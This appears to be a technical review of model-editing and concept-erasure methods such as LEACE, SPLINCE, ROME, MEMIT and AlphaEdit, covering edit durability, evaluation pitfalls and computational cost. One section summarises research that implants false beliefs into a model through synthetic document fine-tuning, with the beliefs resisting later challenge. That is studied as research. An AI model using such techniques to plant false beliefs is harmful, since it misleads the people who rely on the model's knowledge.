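How much erasing a concept affects a task depends on the angle between the concept and task directions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the cosine of this angle is ρ, deleting the concept with an orthogonal projection shortens a unit task direction to length √(1 − ρ²). Each extra direction that an eraser deletes can also overlap with the task. This is one reason INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions of BERT to hide part of speech, is a poor choice.

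Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated features with variance one. Suppose the concept covaries with them along (1, 0) and the task along (0.8, 0.6). LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which removes the concept but also shortens the task direction to (0, 0.6). Similarly, removing gender from the biographies removes some information about profession, because many professions are associated with gender.

Holstege and colleagues try to avoid the loss with SPLINCE, which adds a constraint to LEACE. The covariance between the features and the concept must still become zero, but the covariance between the features and the task must not change. SPLINCE is the linear map that meets both conditions with the smallest mean squared change to the features, and it also has a closed form. No solution exists if the features covary with the task only along directions that must be erased.

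In the example, SPLINCE turns (x₁, x₂) into (1.33x₂, x₂). This map sends the concept direction to zero and leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. It also increases the mean squared change from 1 to 2.8 and lengthens some vectors. For example, (0, 1) becomes (1.33, 1), which has a length of 1.67. *Hidden not Deleted* proves that any linear map that keeps one direction and deletes another must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1/sin θ. When θ is 5 degrees, that factor is 11.5.

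### When the added constraint makes no difference

In the example, SPLINCE's output contains no more information than LEACE's, because both depend only on x₂. An invertible linear map converts one output into the other, so a linear classifier trained from scratch makes the same predictions on either one, provided its weights aren't penalized and its loss has a single best solution. Holstege and colleagues prove this for projections that delete the same directions.

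With a penalty, the outputs are no longer equivalent. To produce the score x₂ from LEACE's output, a classifier needs weights whose squares sum to 1. With SPLINCE's output, the sum can be as low as 0.36, so the penalty suppresses the task signal less. Holstege and colleagues tested this by refitting a penalised classifier to distinguish professors from other people after removing gender. As they strengthened the association between gender and profession in the training data, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL on test data without that association.

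The constraint also matters if the classifier stays frozen. In the example, a frozen classifier that scores 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ outputs 0.6x₂ after LEACE and 1.67x₂ after SPLINCE. The second score is larger but correlates equally with the task. The test on Llama models aimed to remove stereotypes about professions and keep factual gender, and SPLINCE had a similar effect there. The table shows how much one extra point for stereotype and one for factual gender each multiplied the odds of "he" over "she".

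| Stereotype / factual gender | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.20 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

SPLINCE preserved the dependence on factual gender better than LEACE in Llama 3. In both Llama 2 models, however, it made that dependence much stronger than in the unedited model, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers. They also acknowledge that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

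The chest X-rays provide an independent check on the equivalence result. On these images, LEACE had removed much of the linear signal for a collapsed lung along with the signal for a chest tube. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports that for retrained linear classifiers, SPLINCE's AUROC differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. An editor who expects users to retrain has to change which directions the eraser deletes, as TC-LEACE does.

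### When exact erasure deletes everything

LEACE's projection matrix P must satisfy PC = 0, where C holds the covariances between the features and the concept. If the columns of C span the whole space, the only solution is P = 0, and every input gets the same output. A two-class concept gives C only one independent column, so it cannot cause this in a representation of more than one dimension. A concept that is a long vector can, such as the set of expert features that Tello Ayala and colleagues compare with a model's representation.

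The strength of the association doesn't matter, so in their four-feature case exact LEACE deletes even the two features with correlations of only 0.3. The problem is worse with real data, because sampling noise makes almost every estimated covariance slightly nonzero. If the concept has at least as many independent components as the representation has dimensions, exact LEACE will usually delete the whole representation, even if the concept and the representation are unrelated.

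Subtracting what the expert features predict is less destructive. In the same case, it leaves 91 per cent of the variance of each weakly related feature recoverable, but also 51 per cent of the variance of a feature whose correlation with its expert version is 0.7. It also requires the expert features for every new input. Tello Ayala and colleagues tested their method, which leaves directions below a chosen correlation unchanged, on synthetic images with correlations of 0.95 for one feature and 0.3 for two others. A linear probe could then recover 71 and 64 per cent of the variance of the two weakly shared features, and 5 per cent for the strongly shared one. A quadratic probe still recovered 82 per cent for the strongly shared feature, so the method had not fully hidden it.

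## Do edits last and carry over to other models?

An edit can pass every test at first and still fail later. More edits may overwrite it, further training may erase it, or it may not hold when someone asks about the fact in another language. An editing method can also fail on a model whose layers differ from those of the models it was developed on. Most of the evidence concerns closed-form methods, and some of it depends heavily on how researchers score an edit.

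### Gradual decline, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time and kept retesting the earlier ones. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and neighbouring facts. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose most of the earlier edits, fail ordinary language tasks and stop learning new facts reliably. MEMIT declined in the same way but more slowly. In one run on GPT-J it collapsed after about 1,400 edits, and it lost roughly a third as many facts as ROME.

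The gradient-based baselines retained even less. Capped fine-tuning wrote each new fact but soon retained only a few earlier ones, and MEND failed almost immediately.

ROME's sudden collapse came from a programming error. Some edits broke the model even when they were the first ones made, and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these failures to the published code, which used the key of the plain prompt in some places where ROME's formula uses the averaged key. The correct formula divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is a squared length. The code divided by a product of two different keys, which can be close to zero even when both keys are long. As an exaggerated example, if C is the identity matrix, the averaged key is (1, 0), and the plain key is (0.05, 1), then the denominator falls from 1 to 0.05 and the update becomes 20 times as large.

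With the error corrected, GPT-J's efficacy after 5,000 successive edits was 97.9 per cent instead of 62.4. The gradual decline remained, with specificity at 80.6 per cent when each edit started from the original model and 59.5 per cent after 5,000 successive edits. The error also does not explain MEMIT's collapse, because the edits that preceded the collapse did no such harm when Gupta and colleagues made them first.

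### AlphaEdit at 5,000 and 10,000 edits

The original AlphaEdit experiments stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan matched the original scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact.

| CounterFact (%) | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 93.4 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.7 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 60.8 / 52.9 |
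| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 13.6 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 90.9 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 47.5 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 47.1 / 44.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 / 24.5 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 94.6 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 49.1 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 48.7 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 18.1 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 96.1 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 48.9 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 89.7 / 62.2 |

All three measures only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that has lost all knowledge of the subject will still pass about half the time. Three scores near 50 per cent are therefore a sign that the model has collapsed. Efficacy rises in such a collapse, because an unedited model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one and so starts far below 50 per cent.

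GPT-J's apparent recovery is hard to believe. The standard errors imply that each score covers all edits up to that point. About 2,590 edits were therefore failing after the first 5,000, yet only about 220 of all 10,000 failed at the end. More than 2,300 failed edits would have had to start working without being reapplied. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

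Their other tests suggest that the scores at 5,000 edits are wrong. GPT-J's results on six language tasks show no dip at that point. Llama3-8B also still worked fairly well after 5,000 edits, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.52 on MMLU, compared with 0.61 before editing. That score then fell to 0.19 after 7,000 edits and 0.11 after 10,000, while the model's reported CounterFact scores improved. In the BetaEdit experiments, which used a stricter measure and made edits one at a time, AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 95.9 per cent in GPT-J after 5,000 edits but had already failed in LLaMA3. AlphaEdit probably does break down in Llama3-8B somewhere above 3,000 edits, while GPT-J probably withstands many more.

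The general tests also revealed damage that CounterFact did not detect. Llama3.2-3B had an efficacy of 97.5 per cent after 2,000 edits, but its MMLU score had already fallen from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000. In Llama3-8B, editing eventually affected refusals too. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. The model's XSTest score stayed between 0.70 and 0.84 through 5,000 edits, then dropped to 0.33 at 6,000, which is roughly the score of a model that treats every request alike.

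No gradient-based method went through the same test. LocFT-BF kept near-perfect efficacy at 100,000 facts, but it trained on all of them together.

### Two models in which AlphaEdit failed

Suresh and Hariharan also applied AlphaEdit to newer models. It worked well in Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8 per cent efficacy after 2,000 CounterFact edits, and in two small Llama 3.2 models. In Phi-3, efficacy rose only from 46.4 to 48.9 per cent, and in Gemma-2 it reached only 45.3 per cent. On ZsRE, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 both scored below 1 per cent after editing, lower than before.

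They suspect that Phi-3's fused matrices might lead AlphaEdit to edit at the wrong layer or token. Phi-3 stores the attention layer's query, key and value matrices as a single matrix, and does the same with two matrices in the feed-forward block. This explanation is weak, because multiplying by stacked matrices gives the same numbers as multiplying by each one separately, and the matrix that AlphaEdit changes is not fused. Their diagnostics suggest that the problem is the test itself. Before any edit, Phi-3 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 as the capital of France and "Berlin" 0.00017, although it wrote fluent and accurate text about the same subjects. The test did not detect this basic knowledge, so it cannot show whether an edit worked.

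The proposed cause for Gemma-2 is more convincing. This model normalises the output of each feed-forward block, rescaling it to a standard size before adding it to the rest of the representation. AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the model adds the edited output without rescaling it. If an edit changes a block's output from (1, 0) to (10, 0), for example, normalisation cancels the change.

If an AlphaEdit update leaves the output for a protected key unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too. Suresh and Hariharan's further suggestion that normalisation may undermine AlphaEdit's protection of old facts therefore does not follow. Normalisation can explain why the model fails to learn new facts, but the fall in ZsRE accuracy from 10.9 to 0.4 per cent needs another explanation, such as very large updates in a null space that is only approximate.

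Fine-tuning depends less on such details, because backpropagation accounts for every normalisation. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF also works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. But Suresh and Hariharan did not fine-tune Phi-3 or Gemma-2, the two models where AlphaEdit failed, so there is no direct comparison on them.

### Why scores for the same method conflict

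One discrepancy in the AlphaEdit reproduction remains partly unexplained. Fang and colleagues had Llama3-8B write short texts about the edited subjects and scored how well these matched reference texts about the new answer. They reported a score of 32.4, but Suresh and Hariharan obtained 3.4 and found a fault in the code that generates text for several prompts at once. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem, although every probability-based score had matched the original.

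Scores based on probabilities can be good even when the generated text is bad, because they test much less. CounterFact only compares the probabilities of two answers, and ZsRE scores usually rely on teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that would have begun with "Albert" can still predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" when given the correct preceding names, which earns it a score of two thirds.

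Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these habits inflate the results. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and they edited only facts the model had got wrong. Six editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent success on QAEdit in Llama-2-7B, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual tests. To find the cause, they changed one part of the evaluation at a time on 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning baseline.

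| Llama-3-8B, success rate (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add instructions to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Let the model generate the answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Do not cut the answer at the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop came from the last change, removing the cut-off. Without instructions in the prompt, this lowered FT-M's success rate from 100 to 20.2 per cent. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued, repeating it or adding something false. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, replied that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

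These differences explain much of the disagreement between papers. AlphaEdit's efficacy on ZsRE in LLaMA3 was 94.5 per cent in its original tests but 64.5 per cent in the LocFT-BF comparison, where models had to generate their answers. The original tests used 2,000 edits and the LocFT-BF comparison used 3,000, so scoring may not account for the whole gap.

Under stricter scoring, neither approach has a clear advantage when each edit starts from a fresh model. ROME beat FT-M in five of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. But after Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row, Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 still answered 53.1, 45.4 and 22.9 per cent of the edited questions correctly with FT-M, and almost none with ROME or MEMIT. FT-M also damaged the models' other knowledge, with scores of 7.2, 20.4 and 0.4 per cent on unrelated questions.

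Yang and colleagues used the corrected version of ROME, which had retained 97.9 per cent of 5,000 edits in GPT-J on the lenient measure. In their experiment it scored between 3 and 11 per cent even with teacher forcing, so the choice of model and dataset must matter as well as the scoring. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch. When the researchers gave it 100 facts in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the later ones.

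### After further fine-tuning

Organisations often fine-tune an edited model for a new task. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edits survive this fine-tuning and directly compared closed-form and gradient-based edits. They changed 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, using ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and MALMEN, which trains an auxiliary network to propose updates and combines them by least squares. They also tracked 100 unedited facts for comparison.

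They then trained the edited models on one of four kinds of data: ordinary web text, true statements in CounterFact's format, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and questions with model answers. None of this data concerned the edited facts. The models retained about 80 per cent of the unedited facts after editing, and this share held through all four kinds of training, but they lost the edited facts more easily. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT retained the fewest edits after training on web text, reviews and questions. Models edited with MALMEN did best overall, and lost edits faster than unedited facts only when trained on the statements in CounterFact's format.

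ROME, however, kept the most edits after training in that format. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the form of the prompt, so training in the same form does less harm. Gupta and colleagues had found a related weakness on ZsRE. When they rewrote successfully edited questions as sentences to complete, the model failed to give the new answer about 70 per cent of the time.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models and up to 10,000 edits. They fine-tuned edited models on common-sense questions by changing all the weights, with LoRA, or with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the direction and size of the weights separately. The table shows efficacy on ZsRE after 1,000 edits, before and after training with DoRA.

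| Efficacy (%) | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.1 → 85.3 | 77.9 → 45.2 | 51.4 → 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.3 → 81.7 | 93.1 → 55.1 | 93.2 → 51.5 |
| MEND | 68.3 → 49.8 | 66.6 → 48.9 | 71.2 → 53.0 |

MEND, the gradient-based method, lost about a quarter of its efficacy in every model. The closed-form methods lost between a tenth and nearly half of theirs, but they usually started higher, and AlphaEdit still finished ahead of MEND in two of the three models. Training all the weights had even less predictable effects. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, such training hardly changed efficacy in GPT-J but reduced it to 24.4 per cent in Llama2.

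How well edits appear to survive fine-tuning also depends on the measure. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered efficacy by 30 points on ZsRE but by only 5 on CounterFact, which uses a more lenient measure. When fine-tuning removed an edit, the model did not always return to its original answer. One edit changed the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

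Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they occupy directions that old knowledge does not use, which later training can change without penalty. But plain gradient descent should preserve these edits, because each step changes a weight matrix only along the keys of the training examples and leaves other directions unchanged. LoRA can disturb any direction because it starts from random ones. Training can also alter earlier layers, which changes the key that reaches the edited matrix, so an edit can stop working for its subject even when it is intact.

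This last possibility may explain why the two studies disagree about freezing layers. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers above a threshold. With the threshold at layer 40 of 48, the edited facts survived as well as the unedited ones. Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama2 but trained all the others, including those below the edit. The efficacy of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 100 to 60.3 per cent, little better than the 57.8 per cent that remained when they trained only the edited layers. They conclude that both kinds of partial training erase more edits than full training, but their figures for full training conflict, with 90.6 per cent in one set of results and between 48.6 and 56.9 in another. Freezing every layer up to and including the edited ones should therefore help edits last. Neither study tested LocFT-BF or training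 on many documents about the same fact.

### In other languages

Verma and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested whether its answers also changed in other languages, as they would if the model stored each fact once in a form shared by all languages. AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 97.0 per cent in English, 89.6 in German, 58.7 in Hindi, 57.9 in Chinese and 54.1 in Urdu. The results for the other two methods, ROME and MEMIT, are less informative about transfer because their efficacy was low even in English, at 50.8 and 5.2 per cent respectively.

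The closed form makes it possible to calculate what reaches the other language. Let k₁ be the English key, k₂ the key for the same subject in another language, and r₁ the change that ROME writes for k₁. The change in the output for k₂ is then αr₁, where

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

At layer 20, the average α was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu, so the edit had little effect on the more distant languages.

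A second problem is that the two languages need changes in different directions. Verma and colleagues also made each edit directly in the other language and compared the change it required, r₂, with r₁. If the English change is (1, 0), the average German one is about (0.47, 0.91). The English edit produces only (0.21, 0) at the German key. No value of α can supply the missing 0.91, because ROME can only add multiples of r₁. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced the missing part to between 0.77 and 0.80. r₁ predicted less than 4 per cent of the variation in r₂.

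Verma and colleagues regard this mismatch in direction as the main obstacle. But it cannot explain why German does better than Hindi, since the missing part is about the same for both (0.91 and 0.90). Many different value vectors may lead a model to the same answer, so an edit may not need to reproduce r₂ to succeed. The size of the total gap also correlated only weakly with how much each edit lost in transfer (coefficients between 0.11 and 0.22).

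Bringing the keys closer together helped less than one would predict from α alone. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 to give translations of the same fact similar representations, which raised α from 0.03 to 0.62 for Hindi and from 0.21 to 0.86 for German. ROME's efficacy rose from 46.7 to 59.2 per cent in Urdu and from 33.6 to 39.5 in Chinese, but it barely changed in Hindi and fell from 72.6 to 61.2 in German. The training also lowered scores on XNLI, a multilingual test of reasoning about sentences, by 4 to 8 points. They did not test a gradient-based editor, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on an English fact transfers any better.

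### Facts that follow from the edited one

Changing a fact should also change whatever depends on it. If cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, recipes, oven settings and kitchen safety rules should all be different. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses this and 23 other false claims to compare AlphaEdit with synthetic document fine-tuning in Llama 3.3 70B. For fine-tuning, a language model used a description of each claim to write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. The researchers then trained Llama with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For AlphaEdit, they split the same description into single-sentence edits.

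The tests of the edited models covered practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, questions about direct consequences of the claim, and rough estimates several steps removed from it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Models trained on the documents generally gave answers consistent with the false claim. AlphaEdit often established one aspect of a claim but failed to produce consistent answers about the rest, which agrees with its poor results on MQuAKE in the original tests.

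Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models on the false claims. They told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The claims taught through document training mostly survived, while AlphaEdit's did not. Document training was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

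This is gradient descent's clearest advantage on any of these questions, but much of it comes from the training data. The documents could spell out consequences that AlphaEdit's short statements left out, and the edit generalised less well when Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned only on paraphrases of the description. Fine-tuning on one question and answer per fact, as LocFT-BF does, may therefore do no better than AlphaEdit on implied facts, though Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

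## What each approach costs in time, memory and data

Closed-form editing is fast in concept erasure and image generation because a formula replaces many gradient steps with one calculation. It is often not fast in factual editing, where the usual closed-form methods still run a gradient search for every fact and need hours of preparation for every model.

### Erasing a concept

LEACE needs only averages, covariances and one matrix decomposition. For n vectors of width d, the computation grows as nd² for the covariances and d³ for the decomposition. R-LACE, which searches for a similar edit by gradient descent, repeats a decomposition every time it moves the edit back into the permitted set. *LEACE* reports that its formula was about 100 times faster than R-LACE in tests on BERT.

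LEACE also needs little memory, because it can add each vector's contribution to a running total and then discard the vector. For LLaMA 7B, whose representations have 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix takes about 67 megabytes regardless of the number of tokens.

Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, takes more memory or computation because each eraser depends on the edits made in the layers below it. The fastest procedure saves the edited activations of every token and feeds them to the next layer, which took up to 500 gigabytes of memory or disk space. Saving nothing and rerunning the lower layers each time avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers, to about 16 times as much for a 32-layer model.

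### Where the time goes in a factual edit

Yang and colleagues, who developed LocFT-BF, timed several methods on 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B. AlphaEdit took 12.3 seconds per edit and MEMIT 9.9, while LocFT-BF, which fine-tunes a single matrix, took 0.27. The researchers attribute the closed-form methods' longer times to "additional matrix calculation". These methods compute the covariance of the keys once per model, search for a target value once per fact, and solve for the weight change once per batch and layer.

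The search takes most of the time per edit. In MEMIT's 10,000 edits to GPT-J, it took about seven times as long as the weight changes. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. They stopped the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable one in every training context, and left the rest of the method unchanged. In Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's time fell from 9.44 to 3.43 seconds per edit and MEMIT's from 8.71 to 3.31. The search therefore accounted for at least 64 per cent of AlphaEdit's time. The shorter search also raised AlphaEdit's efficacy after 10,000 edits from 72.7 to 88.4 per cent.

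*Learning to Edit* (2024) likewise attributes the slowness of ROME and MEMIT to computing keys and optimising values. UltraEdit solves a linear system without searching for values, and in the comparison by Yang and colleagues it took 0.22 seconds per edit, slightly less than LocFT-BF. This is further evidence that the matrix calculation isn't what makes ROME and MEMIT slow.

By a rough count of multiplications, searching for a fact's target value by gradient descent takes more computation than the closed-form solve. A key in LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so one solve takes up to about 14,336³, or three trillion, multiplications, and solving at five layers takes up to about 15 trillion. In the search, running one token forward through the model's eight billion weights takes about eight billion multiplications, and the backward pass to the layer with the target value takes about six billion.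 A search with 25 steps on five prompts of 20 tokens each therefore needs about 35 trillion multiplications per fact. A batch of 100 facts shares the same five solves, which then add only 0.15 trillion per fact.

The solve takes up a larger share of the time when edits are made one at a time. *LOKI* times single edits on an H200 GPU, and its figures imply about 21 seconds for AlphaEdit and 11 for MEMIT, excluding preparation. Both methods run a 25-step search, so matrix work probably accounts for much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' explanation is therefore partly right for single edits, but it leaves out what takes the most time for batches.

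LocFT-BF is fast partly because it trains on many facts in each step. In LLaMA it also edits layer 22 of 32, so its backward pass covers only about the top third of the network. Closed-form methods could also process many facts at once, since MEMIT's searches within a batch are independent.

Software and numerical precision also affect editing time. LocFT-BF took 0.04 seconds per edit in the LlamaFactory library instead of 0.27. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports about 9 hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J but 3.6 hours for LLaMA, and attributes the difference to 16-bit arithmetic.

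### Preparing the covariance

Editors usually estimate the covariance from 100,000 Wikipedia samples (about 44 million tokens). *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama 2 7B on one A6000 GPU. For Llama 3 8B, *LOKI* estimates 25 hours on an H200 and 56 hours on an A100.

The estimates for Llama 3 cover all 32 layers, but AlphaEdit edits only layers 4 to 8. Interpolating between *LOKI*'s estimates for individual layers gives about 2.2 hours for those five layers on an H200 and 5.1 hours on an A100. AlphaEdit's projection adds only 30 to 37 seconds per layer on an H200. The software runs the text through the model separately for each layer, so collecting all five covariances in one pass would save more time.

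MEMIT can work with far less text. The matrix it inverts is a sum of rank-one terms kkᵀ, so it is invertible only if the keys include at least d linearly independent ones, where d is the width of a key. The new fact supplies one key, so at least d − 1 must be sampled, or 16,383 for GPT-J. Editing performance suffered at this minimum. With twice as many tokens, GPT-J performed almost as well as with the full sample, but Llama 2 7B needed about ten times the minimum to do so reliably. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4 per cent of the original sample and reduces preparation to minutes.

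This minimum only ensures that the matrix has an inverse, which a small ridge penalty can guarantee without any samples. Protecting old knowledge may require more samples. Gupta and colleagues tested single edits and batches, but not long sequences of edits or their effect on general ability. A small sample is probably riskier for AlphaEdit, which lost specificity when Fang and colleagues reduced its sample size.

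The LOKI method requires no sampling. It edits by gradient descent and projects each step onto the null space of the weight matrix itself, which always exists because the matrix has more inputs than outputs. Each edit takes 17.6 seconds on an H200, but the theory behind the method is weak. *LOKI* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that every direction unused by the training keys lies in this null space. Protecting old knowledge would require the converse, that every direction in the null space is unused by the training keys.

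### Data and settings

LocFT-BF needs no sample of ordinary text, but finding the best place to edit takes time. The search on LLaMA-3-8B used 160 training runs of 1,000 facts each, which would take 12 hours at 0.27 seconds per fact. Spread over 3,000 edits, this adds 14 seconds per edit and removes most of LocFT-BF's speed advantage. Editors can skip the search by reusing a published location, as Yang and colleagues did for larger Qwen models. AlphaEdit also reuses layers chosen for MEMIT.

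Closed-form methods also require choosing settings. *LOKI*'s experiments use a size penalty of 1 for AlphaEdit on Llama and Mistral but 10 on GPT-J. For LLaMA, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* lowers MEMIT's weight on old associations from the usual 15,000 to 4,000. Trying another penalty takes fairly little compute, because the editor can reuse the covariance and the target values and repeat only the solve, whereas changing the step size in fine-tuning requires training again.

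The amount of data needed depends more on the goal than on the choice between formulas and gradients. MEMIT and LocFT-BF can each teach a model a fact from one prompt and its answer, while ProFS used 500 sentence pairs to reduce toxicity. LEACE needs a label for every example used to fit it. MEND needs a separate set of edits to train its auxiliary network, and the method in *Learning to Edit* takes about nine hours to teach a model to follow edits supplied in the prompt. Teaching a model a false claim and its consequences took 40,000 generated documents.

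### Memory

One covariance matrix for LLaMA-3-8B takes 0.8 gigabytes in 32-bit precision and has 3.5 times as many entries as the weight matrix it is used to edit. For each layer, AlphaEdit stores two matrices of this size, the projection and the record of past keys, so five layers take about 8 gigabytes. Fine-tuning one weight matrix with Adam, an optimiser that stores two running averages per weight, takes about 0.7 gigabytes for the gradient and the averages.

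In Qwen2.5-72B, each matrix that the closed-form methods need would take 3.5 gigabytes, while the model's own weights take about 145. These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' argument that the matrices make larger models practically infeasible to edit. Running millions of tokens through such a large model is probably the greater obstacle, and a smaller sample would reduce it.

### Repeating and undoing an edit

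*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) compares how these costs grow. A dense decomposition takes time proportional to d³ and memory proportional to d². After storing the result, an editor needs only d² operations to apply it to another edit. Methods that keep all t past keys and recompute their null space need memory proportional to dt and time proportional to dt².

New edits change the matrix, but the editor need not invert it from scratch. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) updates the inverse directly with the Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change. This reduces the number of multiplications for a single edit from d³ to roughly d², or from trillions to hundreds of millions in LLaMA-3-8B. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves that a running update can give the same weights as solving for all the edits together,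 without storing every key and value, though rounding errors can build up in practice.

LocFT-BF has to retrain on all the facts so far whenever new ones arrive. At 0.27 seconds per fact, retraining after each of 1,000 arrivals would take about 38 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for AlphaEdit at 12.3 seconds per edit. Retraining after every 100 facts instead would take 25 minutes in total.

With either approach, an editor who has kept a copy of the original matrices can easily undo all the edits together. Removing one edit from many is easier with a closed-form update. MEMIT's update for a batch has the form BA⁻¹, where B and A are sums with one term for each new fact, and A also has a term for old knowledge. An editor who has kept a fact's key and residual can subtract that fact's terms from both sums and recompute the update.

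An editor can remove one edit from a joint closed-form update by subtracting that edit's terms and solving again. For example, suppose the term for old knowledge is the identity matrix, and two edits with keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) each require a change of 1. The joint update is (0.6, 0.2). Subtracting the first edit's terms and solving again gives (0.33, 0.33), which is the update for the second edit alone. Subtracting the first edit's standalone update, (0.5, 0), from the joint update gives (0.1, 0.2), which is wrong. The method is exact for one layer but only approximate for several, because edits to lower layers change the keys above them. To remove an edit made with LocFT-BF, the editor has to restore the original matrix and retrain on the remaining facts.

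### Image generators

Closed-form edits to image generators need neither the search nor the large text sample, and their matrices are smaller. Text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so a solve takes about 6,500 times fewer multiplications than in LLaMA-3-8B.

Li and colleagues timed the removal of 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from this model. RECE is another closed-form method.

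| Method | 10 celebrities | 50 celebrities | 100 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConAbl (trained) | 900 s | 4,500 s | 9,000 s |
| MACE (trained, then merged by formula) | 207 s | 936 s | 1,736 s |
| RECE (formula) | 2.5 s | 6.3 s | 11.0 s |
| SPEED (formula) | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 5.0 s |
| UCE (formula) | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 s |

ConAbl takes 90 seconds for each celebrity, while UCE and SPEED handle all of them in one calculation and slow down very little as more are added. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference on an Nvidia 3090, where UCE and their double projection took a few seconds and ESD, ConceptPrune and AGE took minutes to hours. Closed-form methods lose some of this advantage when they have to generate images first, as PURE does to find its directions and UCE does to adjust gender proportions.

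### Measured times

The times for preparing Llama 3 8B are estimates, and a dash means that the hardware is unknown.

| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing GPT-J for MEMIT | A6000 | 36 h |
| Preparing all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B | H200 / A100 | 25 h / 56 h |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits to GPT-J: search / weight changes | – | 6.54 h / 0.90 h |
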